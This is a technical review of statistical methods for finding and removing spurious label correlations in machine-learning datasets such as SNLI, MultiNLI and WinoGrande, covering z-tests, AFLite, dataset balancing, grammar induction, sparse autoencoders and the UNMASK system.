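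Whether small skews in common words matter then depends on how they affect models' predictions. Gardner and colleagues argue that they do matter. They found that when the input is a single high-z word, models' predictions lean towards the label associated with that word.

### What the test finds

Gardner and colleagues flagged many more words in SNLI than one would expect from a PMI scan. These include familiar words such as "nobody", "sleeping", "cat" and "outdoors". But "for" and "to" have the highest z for neutral, and "there" ranks first and "near" fifth for entailment. None of these four was among the top words in the PMI scan by Gururangan and colleagues.

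These small words fit the writers' routines. Writers usually needed "to" or "for" when they added a purpose to a neutral hypothesis, and the true caption in the instructions' worked example begins with "there". A PMI scan finds the rare, vivid words that a habit produces, and the z-test can also find the common function words.

Chen computed z for SNLI after removing very common words, a step that would normally discard "for", "to" and "there". Among tokens that occurred between 1,000 and 10,000 times, "sleeping" had the highest z, at 80.

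Gardner and colleagues also applied the test to a classic parsing problem, deciding whether a prepositional phrase attaches to a verb or a noun. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" attaches to the verb, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" attaches to the noun. They took ambiguous cases from a collection of parsed English web text, used each pair of verb and preposition as a feature, and tested whether the pair predicted the attachment. Many pairs lay above or close to the threshold, including "go" with "for" and "have" with "on". An earlier study had found that parsers often failed on such sentences after small edits that changed the attachment, and Gardner and colleagues suggest that reliance on these pairs could explain the failures.

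This evidence is weaker than that from SNLI, because the threshold in their plot is z = 1.96, without a correction for the number of pairs. About 5% of pairs with no real preference would cross it in one direction or the other. Gardner and colleagues also use knowledge of grammar to overrule the statistic in one case, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim. The pair "have" and "of" almost always occurs with attachment to the noun, but they say that this is not an artifact, because "of" can attach to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic English.

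The test can find cues that are new to a dataset because it needs no list of suspect words. *WANLI* (2022), an inference dataset produced by crowd workers and the language model GPT-3, had fewer of the known correlations than MultiNLI but also had its own distinct ones. The feature doesn't have to be a word. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) used the same statistic for word pairs, hypothesis length, overlap with the premise, and the predictions of a model given only the hypothesis.

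### Testing while the dataset is being built

The easiest time to run the test is before a dataset is finished. Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) did this for *JAMP*, a Japanese inference dataset about time. They generated the data by filling templates with names, verbs and dates, and ran the test as they went, at the 0.01 level with a Bonferroni correction. When they found a word correlated with a label, they changed the vocabulary or the templates.

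Some of the original templates tied a word to a label. In one, the premises that Smith left before Jones and Jones left before Anderson entail the hypothesis that Smith left before Anderson. The team added a counterpart with the same premises and the contradictory hypothesis that Smith left after Anderson. In the finished training set, only "いた", a verb form that marks a past state or a past continuous action, remained slightly above the significance threshold.

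Sugimoto and colleagues also ran the test on Temporal NLI, an earlier English dataset, and found that many words correlated with the labels. The difference from Jamp is probably real, but its size is hard to judge because Jamp has 9,750 training examples and the team sampled 100,000 from Temporal NLI. For a word that is equally common and equally skewed in both, z would be about 3.2 times as high in the larger sample.

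Jamp passed the test but was not free of shortcuts either. Models fine-tuned on some patterns of reasoning about time did far worse on unseen patterns. One version of RoBERTa scored 97% on the patterns it had seen and 44.5% on those it had not. The unseen patterns were harder by design, which accounts for some of the gap. But the model also tended to repeat the label of a similar-looking training problem when the correct answer had changed, so the team concluded that it was using superficial features of the sentences. A test of one word at a time can't detect that kind of cue, as *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) also points out.

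### Pizza, sushi and the causal objection

Eisenstein (2022) questions the standard itself in *Informativeness and Invariance*. Suppose that "amazing" correlates with positive reviews, and so does "pizza", because the reviewers like pizza. Gardner and colleagues treat the two correlations alike. But it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, while few would use "amazing" to mean something bad. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" also leaves the review positive, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

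To make the difference exact, Eisenstein builds a toy grammar in which every sentence has three parts: a food, a linking verb that may be negated, and a description. The sentiment depends only on the last two. The grammar produces the four combinations of food and sentiment with these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

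If α is 0.2, then 60% of the sentences about pizza are positive, and the z-test should flag "pizza" after about 615 occurrences. The word correlates with the label but doesn't affect it, since replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. A model that relies on the word will make errors if reviewers somewhere else prefer sushi.

The reverse can also happen. In the grammar, a positive review can be "was great" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative one "was disappointing" or "wasn't great". If each of the four makes up a quarter of the data, "great" and "wasn't" each occur equally often in positive and negative reviews, so both have a z of about zero. The dataset meets the competency standard for these words, although adding or removing the negation always reverses the sentiment.

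That perfect balance is also very unlikely. Take 100 positive reviews, of which 90 say "was great" and 10 say "wasn't disappointing", and 100 negative ones, of which 80 say "was disappointing" and 20 say "wasn't great". These writers use negation less than half the time, as most people do. As a result, 82% of the reviews with "great" are positive, but only a third of those with "wasn't" are. For neither word to carry information about the label, exactly half of the reviews of each kind would have to contain a negation. Every further rule in the grammar adds conditions like this, so Eisenstein expects real language almost never to meet the standard. Gardner and colleagues attribute deviations to bias in the people who make datasets, but this argument suggests that explanation is too narrow.

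The test can separate the rows of the following table, but not the columns:

| | Changing the word can change the correct label | Changing the word never changes the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated with the label | "Great", when reviewers seldom negate | "Pizza", when reviewers like pizza |
| Not correlated | "Great", when both kinds of review use it equally often | "Pizza", when opinions of it are evenly split |

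Only the top right cell contains the kind of correlation that Eisenstein thinks dataset builders should remove. Finding such correlations requires knowledge of the task, for instance that the actors' identities should not affect the sentiment of a film review.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn the columns into measurable quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in an example that has it would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. The film title "Titanic" scores low on both for a review's sentiment. "Not" scores high on necessity for contradiction, because deleting it from "The differential will not grow" usually changes how the sentence relates to its premise. But it scores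 low on sufficiency, because adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis doesn't necessarily make it a contradiction.

The distinction affects how to test a model for reliance on a word. One can replace "Titanic" with another title and check that the prediction stays the same. Replacing "not" should change the prediction, so the test has to keep the word and vary the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that dependence on a single word is not always a fault. Depending on "not" is a fault if the model ignores the words it combines with.

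### What survives

The claim that every single-word correlation is spurious is inaccurate as a description of language, and it excludes knowledge that a reader needs. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that people are generally happy to receive a gift, and that a competent reader assumes so unless the context suggests otherwise.

The standard is easier to defend as a design goal for a test set. If "great" and "wasn't" are both uninformative on their own, a program can't score above chance by looking at either word alone and has to combine them. Gardner and colleagues want a test of understanding to require this, even if no natural collection of reviews meets the standard.

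The z-test is still useful as a screen. Eisenstein grants that correlation is a "necessary but insufficient condition" for a spurious correlation in the causal sense, so an auditor looking for single words like "pizza" can check only the flagged words, provided the dataset is large enough for the test to detect a skew that matters. The auditor then has to decide whether changing each flagged word could change the correct answer. This is easy for "pizza" in a restaurant review. It is harder for "to" in SNLI, where the word marks a purpose. The writer may have added that purpose out of habit, but it also makes the hypothesis go beyond the caption, so the word can reflect both a writing habit and a real difference in the correct answer.

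## What balancing a dataset can and cannot remove

Once an auditor judges a flagged feature to be an artifact, the obvious remedy is to balance the dataset so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Dataset builders do this by adding, editing, or removing examples.

### Adding examples

VQA is a dataset of questions about images. According to Schwartz and Stanovsky, its successor, VQA 2.0, pairs each question with a second image for which the answer is different. For instance, "Who is wearing glasses?" appears with two photographs that have different answers. If every question has such a pair of images, a program that ignores the images can be right on at most half of the examples, however complex it is, because the two examples in each pair contain exactly the same text.

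The guarantee covers only what the paired examples share, so cues in the images can remain. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, is a common test of whether a model that detects blond hair relies on gender. Balancing blond and non-blond portraits by gender would still leave other cues, because hair colour in CelebA also correlates with hair length and waviness, as *DDB* (2025) points out. The paper's method adds generated images, including portraits with short, straight blond hair.

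### Editing examples

Gardner and colleagues worked out when small edits remove a bias. In their model, an editor draws an example from a biased dataset and changes some words, and a person then labels the new text. Suppose 300 reviews contain "amazing", 200 positive and 100 negative, and the editor keeps that word but changes others. If the edits flip the label half the time, the edited reviews include 100 + 50 = 150 positive ones, an even split. If the edits never flip the label, 200 are still positive, and if they always flip it, 100 are, which reverses the bias.

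The general formula also allows for words that the editor adds. Let r be the rejection rate from the earlier model of biased writing, which is 0.5 in this example. Among edited texts that contain the word, let s be the share whose label changed, called the edit sensitivity, and e the share in which the editor added the word. The positive share is then

p = [1 − r(s − es + e/2)] / (2 − r).

This equals one half only if r = 0, s = 1/2 or e = 1. The first case needs no repair, and the last is impractical because editors would have to add every word wherever it was missing. The remaining option is s = 1/2, which means flipping the label half the time.

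The proof assumes that the words in a text, the choice of which words to change, and the label flips are independent of one another. Gardner and colleagues doubt that human editors can satisfy this assumption. Someone who turns a negative review into a positive one will often replace "awful" with "amazing", so the new word appears with its usual label. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat the result as a guideline and advise dataset builders to keep checking the edited data for artifacts.

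The formula was compared with two existing sets of edits. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the words had a median edit sensitivity of 0.429. Many words in the original questions leaned towards the positive label, but almost all words in the edited questions were within the range expected by chance. The formula predicts a similar result, since with r = 0.5 and no added words, a sensitivity of 0.429 lowers the positive share from 67% to 52%. However, if there were fewer edited questions than originals, the test would flag fewer words even with the same bias.

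In the IMDb film reviews, every edit flipped the label, giving a sensitivity of 1.00, and the plot of word statistics looked much the same before and after editing. Swapping "amazing" for "awful" would leave the plot similar because each word keeps its usual label. Keeping "amazing" and reversing the rest of the review would reverse each word's skew, but the plot would still hardly change because it shows many words, some skewed toward each label.

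The rule of flipping the label half the time applies to the edited reviews on their own. If they are merged with the originals, the edited reviews need to offset the original skew. In the example of 300 reviews, keeping the word and always flipping the label gives 100 positive and 200 negative edited reviews, which exactly balance the 200 positive and 100 negative originals.

### Filtering by z-statistic

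In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues used the z-statistic to decide which examples to keep. Their algorithm, z-filtering, builds a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it computes z for every feature in the examples accepted so far and lists the 20 features with the highest z for each label. It then rejects any new example that contains a feature on the list for its label.

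They applied z-filtering to SNLI together with new examples written by the language model GPT-2. The strongest feature in the original SNLI was the prediction of a model that sees only the hypothesis, with a z of over 400. In the filtered mixture, no feature had a z much above 17, which is still more than three times the 4.96 threshold Gardner and colleagues used for SNLI.

How much bias a z of 17 represents depends on how common the feature is. If the hypothesis-only model guesses "contradiction" for a third of the examples, its z-statistics imply that those guesses were right about 81% of the time in SNLI and about 35% in the filtered mixture, which is close to chance. But a word that occurs only 140 times has a z of 16.7 even if it always appears with the same label, so the filter can leave that correlation in place.

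When Wu and colleagues filtered SNLI without adding new examples, 127,000 of the 549,000 examples remained. They trained BERT on these and tested it on SNLI-hard, the part of the test set that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. BERT scored 80.5%, compared with 80.3% after training on all of SNLI, a difference well within the variation between runs. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 90.5% to 84.9%. Adding the filtered GPT-2 examples raised the SNLI-hard score to 82.8%. Removing the correlations alone therefore did not improve the model, though it scored about the same on the hard examples with less than a quarter of the training data.

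### Filtering with AFLite

Z-filtering needs a list of features to count. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, needs only an embedding of each example. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it to filter WinoGrande, as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems, then discard those problems.
2. Use this model to compute an embedding of each of the remaining 47,000 or so problems. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
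3. Train a linear classifier, which predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, on 10,000 randomly chosen problems. Record its predictions on the others. Do this 64 times with different random splits.
4. Give each problem a predictability score, the share of its recorded predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the 500 problems with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
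6. Repeat from step 3 until fewer than 500 problems reach 0.75 or no more than 10,000 are left.

In the first round, each problem is outside the training sample in about 50 of the 64 splits. If the classifiers from 40 of those 50 splits get it right, its score is 0.80 and it is a candidate for removal.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) describes this procedure as an approximation to searching all subsets above a minimum size for the one on which such classifiers do worst on held-out examples. There are far too many subsets to try, but the classifiers' expected accuracy on a subset is the average of its examples' predictability scores, so removing the highest-scoring examples first is a reasonable shortcut. The scores have to be recomputed after each removal because they depend on which other examples are left.

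AFLite can find patterns that a word count misses. In one problem it removed from WinoGrande, a monkey loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them exciting, and the solver must decide what "them" refers to. No single word gives the answer, but "exciting" matches "loved" in sentiment, and other problems followed the same pattern. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the divergence between the embeddings of the two answers, which is zero when the distributions are identical. It was 2.53 before filtering, 2.42 after filtering by PMI, and 0.12 after AFLite. Some of AFLite's advantage comes from filtering on the same embeddings used for the measurement.

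Le Bras and colleagues then applied AFLite to SNLI, with these results:

| | All of SNLI | Random subset | AFLite subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| Accuracy of RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| Accuracy of RoBERTa given only the hypothesis | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| Human accuracy | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The fall in human accuracy suggests that AFLite also removes examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. One removed pair has a caption about a smiling man in a green apron and the hypothesis "A man smiles." The embedding comes from a model trained on the task, so it can represent core features as well as artifacts, and the linear classifiers use any feature that helps predict the label. The 48.5% is also hard to interpret because the AFLite subset has many more neutral examples than contradictions, which makes the label easier to guess.

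The result of filtering also depends on the embedding and the type of classifier. Le Bras and colleagues made a synthetic dataset in which the label depends on which of two concentric circles a point belongs to, and gave 75% of the points an extra cue that a linear classifier could use. In the version with the widest gap between the circles, filtering with AFLite cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, but a nonlinear classifier's only from 97.0% to 90.7%. The nonlinear classifier had learned the circles, which were the intended solution, but AFLite would also have left them in place if they had been an artifact. Similarly, when they filtered SNLI with embeddings from an older, weaker model, RoBERTa still scored 78.9% on the remaining examples.

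Training on filtered data gave mixed results. A model trained on a larger AFLite subset of SNLI, with 182,000 examples, did better on the misleading cases in HANS than one trained on all of SNLI. On one of the three kinds of case, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet down to 40% of its size and tested models on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult images. The best model scored 10.4% after training on the filtered images and 8.5% after training on a random 40%, but 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet.

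### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing single words is too little and balancing everything is too much. They make the first point with a training set of four reviews:

| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can classify all four examples correctly by memorising the word pairs. It would then classify "not very good" as positive, because it contains "very good", and would have to guess at "good" alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that removing every spurious correlation requires balancing word pairs too, and then longer combinations.

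Their second example is the XOR function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, like the earlier case of "all" and "not". To balance the pairs as well as the single inputs, one has to add each pair again with the opposite label:

| Input | Original label | Label of the added copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every input now occurs once with each label, so there is nothing left to learn. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text has the same effect on any dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky ask whether there is a "sweet spot" with no spurious correlations but enough signal to learn from, and leave the question open.

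The two tables don't rule one out. Balancing pairs destroys the XOR data because a pair is the whole input. If there are three binary inputs and the label is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, every single input and every pair is balanced, yet the three together determine the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky also assume that nobody can add longer examples at the balancing stage. If dataset builders can, they can balance "not bad" with a correctly labelled negative review such as "not bad, if you enjoy being bored", whereas the copies added to the XOR table have wrong labels.

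If a phrase counts as spurious whenever some context could reverse its usual label, there will always be a longer phrase left to balance, so no amount of balancing can remove every spurious correlation and still leave a model something to learn. Under a narrower definition, such as Eisenstein's, "pizza" is spurious in a restaurant review but "delicious" is not. Dataset builders can then equalise the share of positive reviews across foods and leave the adjectives alone, although most combinations of words are still too rare to test.

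### Training data and test data

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a fully balanced training set would be desirable, because readers need defaults. A person asked who the president of the United States is will name the current one, unless the conversation is about 2019 or the first season of *The West Wing*. A model that had never learned this default would be worse at understanding ordinary questions. They make an exception for social biases, such as links between professions and gender, which there is good reason to stop a model from learning.

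This objection has less force against balanced test sets. A model can still learn from its training data that "not" often signals a contradiction, even if "not" doesn't help predict the test labels. Gardner and colleagues suggest collecting the training and test sets by different processes, so that features of the training data do not predict the test labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves recommend building large test sets instead of large training sets, so the two positions are closer than they appear. An exception is a common-sense test in which the correct answer is the most likely one, because it measures knowledge of the defaults that balancing would remove.

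*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested balancing on models trained to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one or two hospitals. As with the pneumonia classifier, the hospital becomes a cue to the label when disease rates differ between hospitals. Adding a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases. Discarding scans until both hospitals had the same disease rate beat the unbalanced mixture in 45 of those 47 cases, but beat training on a single hospital in only 33. Balancing also worsened the result in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded data.

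Lost data may not be the only reason balancing can fail. When disease rates are equal across hospitals, the hospital alone doesn't help predict disease, but it can still help in combination with the image. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals are ill. At one, a shadow on the scan nearly always means disease, while at the other the scanner also produces shadows in healthy patients. A model that can't distinguish the two hospitals' scans will misclassify some of those with shadows, even if the data are balanced. Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result of this kind to explain why balancing can fail.

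Filtering a test set against current models can leave cues that later models exploit. In HellaSwag, a commonsense test from 2019, a model must choose which of four endings best continues a passage. Its builders used language models to write the wrong endings and kept those that were hard for models of the time to reject. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the passages or replaced them with filler text, and about 68% of newer models' predictions stayed the same. One version of Qwen 2.5 chose the right ending 84% of the time with the passage and 62% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. The questions may have been in some models' training data, but Chizhov and colleagues mainly blame the test itself. They used a language model to check the questions, and it flagged implausible wrong endings in 85% of them.

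Comparing a pruned test with a randomly shortened one shows whether it mattered which questions were removed. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for VSI-Bench, which asks about the sizes, directions and numbers of objects in videos. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". A model fine-tuned on similar questions scored 57.1 with the video and 44.7 without it, a gap of 12.4 points. Removing 54% of the questions using hand-written rules based on answer statistics widened the gap to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4. An automated loop modelled on AFLite widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7.

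The model still scored 32.0 without the video after the hand-written pruning. The pruning also changed what the test covers, since it removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the pruned version as a separate benchmark.

Brown and colleagues' automated pruning did no better than random removal on MMMU, a test that requires specialist knowledge as well as images. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, which Brown and colleagues attribute mostly to what models already know. Balancing the test's answers can't remove that kind of cue. The first step in building a later version, MMMU-Pro, was to drop the questions that text-only models answered correctly.

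## Searching for cues more complex than single words

AFLite can remove examples that share a complex pattern, but it doesn't identify the pattern. Finding a specific pattern, such as "the hypothesis repeats most of the premise's words", requires candidates beyond single words. Testing candidates is easier than finding them, because the counts and significance tests used for words also work for any pattern that a program can mark as present or absent.

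### Grammars learned from the dataset

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, drew candidate features from a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences out of phrases and words. They fitted the grammar to SNLI sentence pairs without using the labels. At the lowest level, each rule produces a pair of words, one for each sentence. The rule "man/woman" puts "woman" in the hypothesis where the premise has "man", and a rule that pairs an empty slot with "tall" adds "tall" to the hypothesis. They then found the most likely tree of rules for each sentence pair, treated each complete branch as a feature, and ranked the branches by mutual information with the label.

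In a sample of 65,000 pairs, the hypothesis replaced the premise's subject with a contrasting one, such as "dog" with "cat", in 1,235 pairs, and 91% of these were contradictions. It added an adjective in another 1,945, and 72% of those were neutral. When Friedman and colleagues ignored the alignment between the sentences and required only that "man" appear somewhere in the premise and "human" somewhere in the hypothesis, the feature also covered pairs like "A man is feeding ducks" and "A man is feeding a human". These simpler features matched more examples but predicted the label less well.

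The method is too slow for long texts. Its running time grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths multiplies the time by 64. Friedman and colleagues therefore had to leave out about a fifth of SNLI. The grammar also uses a single tree for both sentences, which is reasonable for SNLI but less so for pairs with very different structures.

### Descriptions in plain language

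In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used a language model to describe how two groups of texts differ. They showed GPT-3 five texts from each group and asked it to complete a sentence comparing them. Repeating this with different samples gave 60 candidate descriptions. A second model judged which text in each of 400 random pairs better fitted each description, and the system returned the five descriptions that best separated the groups. In 76% of 54 classification tasks, the best version's top five included a description close to a human-written one.

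One of the tasks was SUBJ, a dataset researchers had used to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the objective sentences as plot summaries and the subjective ones as quotes from film reviews, and the dataset's builders had in fact taken them from those sources. The grammar method also picked up this difference in sources, since phrases like "this movie" marked the subjective class and phrases like "his wife" marked the objective one.

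In a spam-detection dataset, the system reported that spam contained more hyperlinks than other messages. Zhong and colleagues then took a model trained on that dataset and tested it on ten of their own messages with links. The model classified all ten as spam, but classified none of them as spam when the links were removed.

The weak point is checking whether a text fits a description. A language model is less reliable than a simple rule at judging whether a message contains a link. Some descriptions also have no agreed meaning, so two people may disagree about which texts are "offensive".

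### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a text's embedding into a list of numbers, only a few of them non-zero, and learns to reconstruct the embedding from that list. This sparsity tends to make each number correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a mention of dogs.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used these numbers as candidate features. They trained an autoencoder on a dataset's embeddings, selected the features that best predicted the label with a regression that sets most weights to zero, and had a language model describe the texts that activated each selected feature. The description is only an approximation of the feature, so it may predict the label less well. Let S be the difference between the average label (from 0 to 1) of texts that have a property and that of texts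 without it. Movva and colleagues proved that

|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(no feature), P(no match)).

Precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. The denominator uses the share of texts in which the feature is inactive and the share that the description doesn't fit. If S is 0.30 for the feature, the lower of precision and recall is 0.85, and both shares are 95%, the bound is 0.15/0.95, or 0.16, so the description's S must be at least 0.14.

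On datasets of headlines, political speeches and restaurant reviews, 45 of the method's 60 descriptions had a statistically significant association with the label, compared with at most 24 for the other methods tested. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the selection step to account for variables the researcher already knows about. An auditor could use this to look for cues that remain after controlling for length.

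Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for correlations between any two features, using an existing autoencoder with about 61,500 named features. They looked for pairs with high normalized PMI but dissimilar names, which excludes obvious pairs like "dog" and "pet". In data used to fine-tune the chatbot Tulu-3, they found that mathematics in the prompt was correlated with "hope" in the response. Many responses to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", because the data's creators had told the model that wrote the responses to include it. Tulu-3 had learned the phrase and sometimes used it when answering programming questions. A language model asked to find correlations in the same data missed this one.

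With 61,500 features, uncorrected tests at the 0.05 level would flag about 3,000 by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) criticizes much interpretability research for having no formal protection against such false positives.

### Patterns as executable expressions

UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava built, has a language model propose patterns but leaves the counting to ordinary code. Its discovery stage works as follows, with the number of patterns left after each step on a balanced sample of 5,000 MultiNLI pairs:

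1. Show GPT-4o batches of 40 examples without labels and ask for up to five patterns per batch. Each pattern comes with a description and a line of Python code that is true or false for any example (625 patterns).
2. Remove patterns whose code or description duplicates another's (395).
3. Run each expression on the examples that prompted it. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the output against the description, and GPT-4o rewrites expressions that don't match (301).
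4. Merge patterns that have similar wording and are true of mostly the same examples, keeping the one that is true of the most examples (172).
5. Test every pattern against every label on 70% of the examples, and retest the significant ones on the other 30%.
6. Score the survivors by odds ratio, coverage and precision, keep the best of each group that tends to occur together, and return the top ten (10).

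One of the resulting expressions, in simplified form, is `words(hypothesis) > 1.5 * words(premise)`.

GPT-4o receives the text of all 5,000 examples in the first step, including those held out for the retest. Because it doesn't receive the labels, it can't fit its patterns to chance associations with them.

### Fisher's exact test and false-discovery control

Ravuru and Srivastava use Fisher's exact test in the fifth step. Suppose 10 of 30 examples are contradictions, and a pattern is true of six examples, five of them contradictions. If the pattern had nothing to do with the label, those six would be a random draw from the 30. Of the 593,775 ways to draw six examples, 5,250 include at least five contradictions, so the probability of drawing that many by chance is about 0.009. Unlike the z-test, this calculation doesn't rely on a normal approximation, so it remains valid for rare patterns.

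With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 tests. The Bonferroni correction would limit the chance of even one false alarm. UNMASK instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of m with iα/m, where α is the chosen rate. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that result along with all those before it. Here is an example with five tests and α = 0.05:

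| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.034 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four results, and Bonferroni flags only the first. On MultiNLI, the Bonferroni limit for 516 tests would have been about 0.0001, while the largest p-value to pass Benjamini–Hochberg was 0.00399. At least 42 results must have passed for the Benjamini–Hochberg limit to be that high. If exactly 42 passed, about two of them could be expected to be false alarms.

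That is reasonable for a screen whose results will be checked further. The guarantee is only approximate here because the original proof assumes independent tests. These tests are dependent, since a pattern that is unusually common in contradictions must be less common under the other labels.

Selecting the strongest of 516 associations favours those that chance has exaggerated, so UNMASK retests each selected association on held-out examples, where it must be significant again with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The retest can't separate artifacts from core features, since both will replicate. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same steps on IMDb film reviews, all ten selected features were based on evaluative words such as "superb" and "stupid", although they had prompted for patterns irrelevant to the task.

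### The ten features in MultiNLI

In this table, precision is the share of examples with the pattern that have the label, and coverage is the share of examples with the label that have the pattern. All figures are for the held-out part.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise; "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 83% | 1.0% |
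| An absolute word such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, but a negative one in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 80% | 1.6% |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in exactly one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 73% | 6.4% |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise; "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 72% | 4.2% |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise; "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 62% | 2.0% |
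| Any of 21 negation words in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 53% | 31.6% |
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 39% | 88.5% |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 54% | 38.7% |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words in the pair | Entailment | 3.08 | 56% | 26.2% |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 60% | 9.1% |

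The ten features fall into about three groups: negation and other absolute words, overlap, and length. All three were already known from earlier work on inference datasets, which is some evidence that the search works. Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never" alone, but the table shows that this figure is for the whole list of 21 negation words.

The pattern with the strongest association has the least evidence. Its coverage of 1.0% and precision of 83% correspond to only about six held-out examples, five of them contradictions. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio is roughly 1.2 to 86. The pattern nevertheless ranked first overall, and was the only one of the ten that failed Ravuru and Srivastava's later tests of reliance for both BERT and RoBERTa.

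An expression can also fail to match its description. The third pattern is described as "contradictory absolute terms" across the two sentences, but its expression is true whenever exactly one sentence contains a word like "never", even if the other contains no absolute term. The automatic check in the third step did not catch this mismatch.

### A comparison with PMI

On CivilComments, PMI's ten highest-ranked words were all insults, and none referred to any of the benchmark's eight identity groups. Six of UNMASK's ten features contained identity words, together covering every group except "male" and "female". The other features included insults and frequent use of "you".

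To measure what this difference was worth, Ravuru and Srivastava used each set of features to repair a BERT model. They formed groups by label and feature, balanced them, and retrained only the model's last layer, a method called deep feature reweighting. The table shows means and standard deviations over three training runs:

| Source of features | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No repair | 59.0% ± 1.3 |
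| PMI | 64.8% ± 6.9 |
| Language model's proposals without the statistical tests | 65.1% ± 4.2 |
| PMI followed by UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2% ± 0.9 |
| UNMASK | 71.8% ± 1.9 |

The statistical tests seem to help however the candidates are produced. But the 71.8% comes from nine features that had also passed a test of reliance. All ten features from the discovery stage gave 70.7% ± 2.8, about 2.5 points above the tested PMI features, with overlapping ranges. The comparison also used only PMI's top ten words, and a longer list or a ranking by z-statistic might have included identity words.

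The order reversed with another repair method, product of experts, where worst-group accuracy was 69.3% with PMI's features and 66.0% with UNMASK's. This method trains a small model on the flagged features alone and combines its predictions with the main model's during training, so the main model gains less from learning those features.

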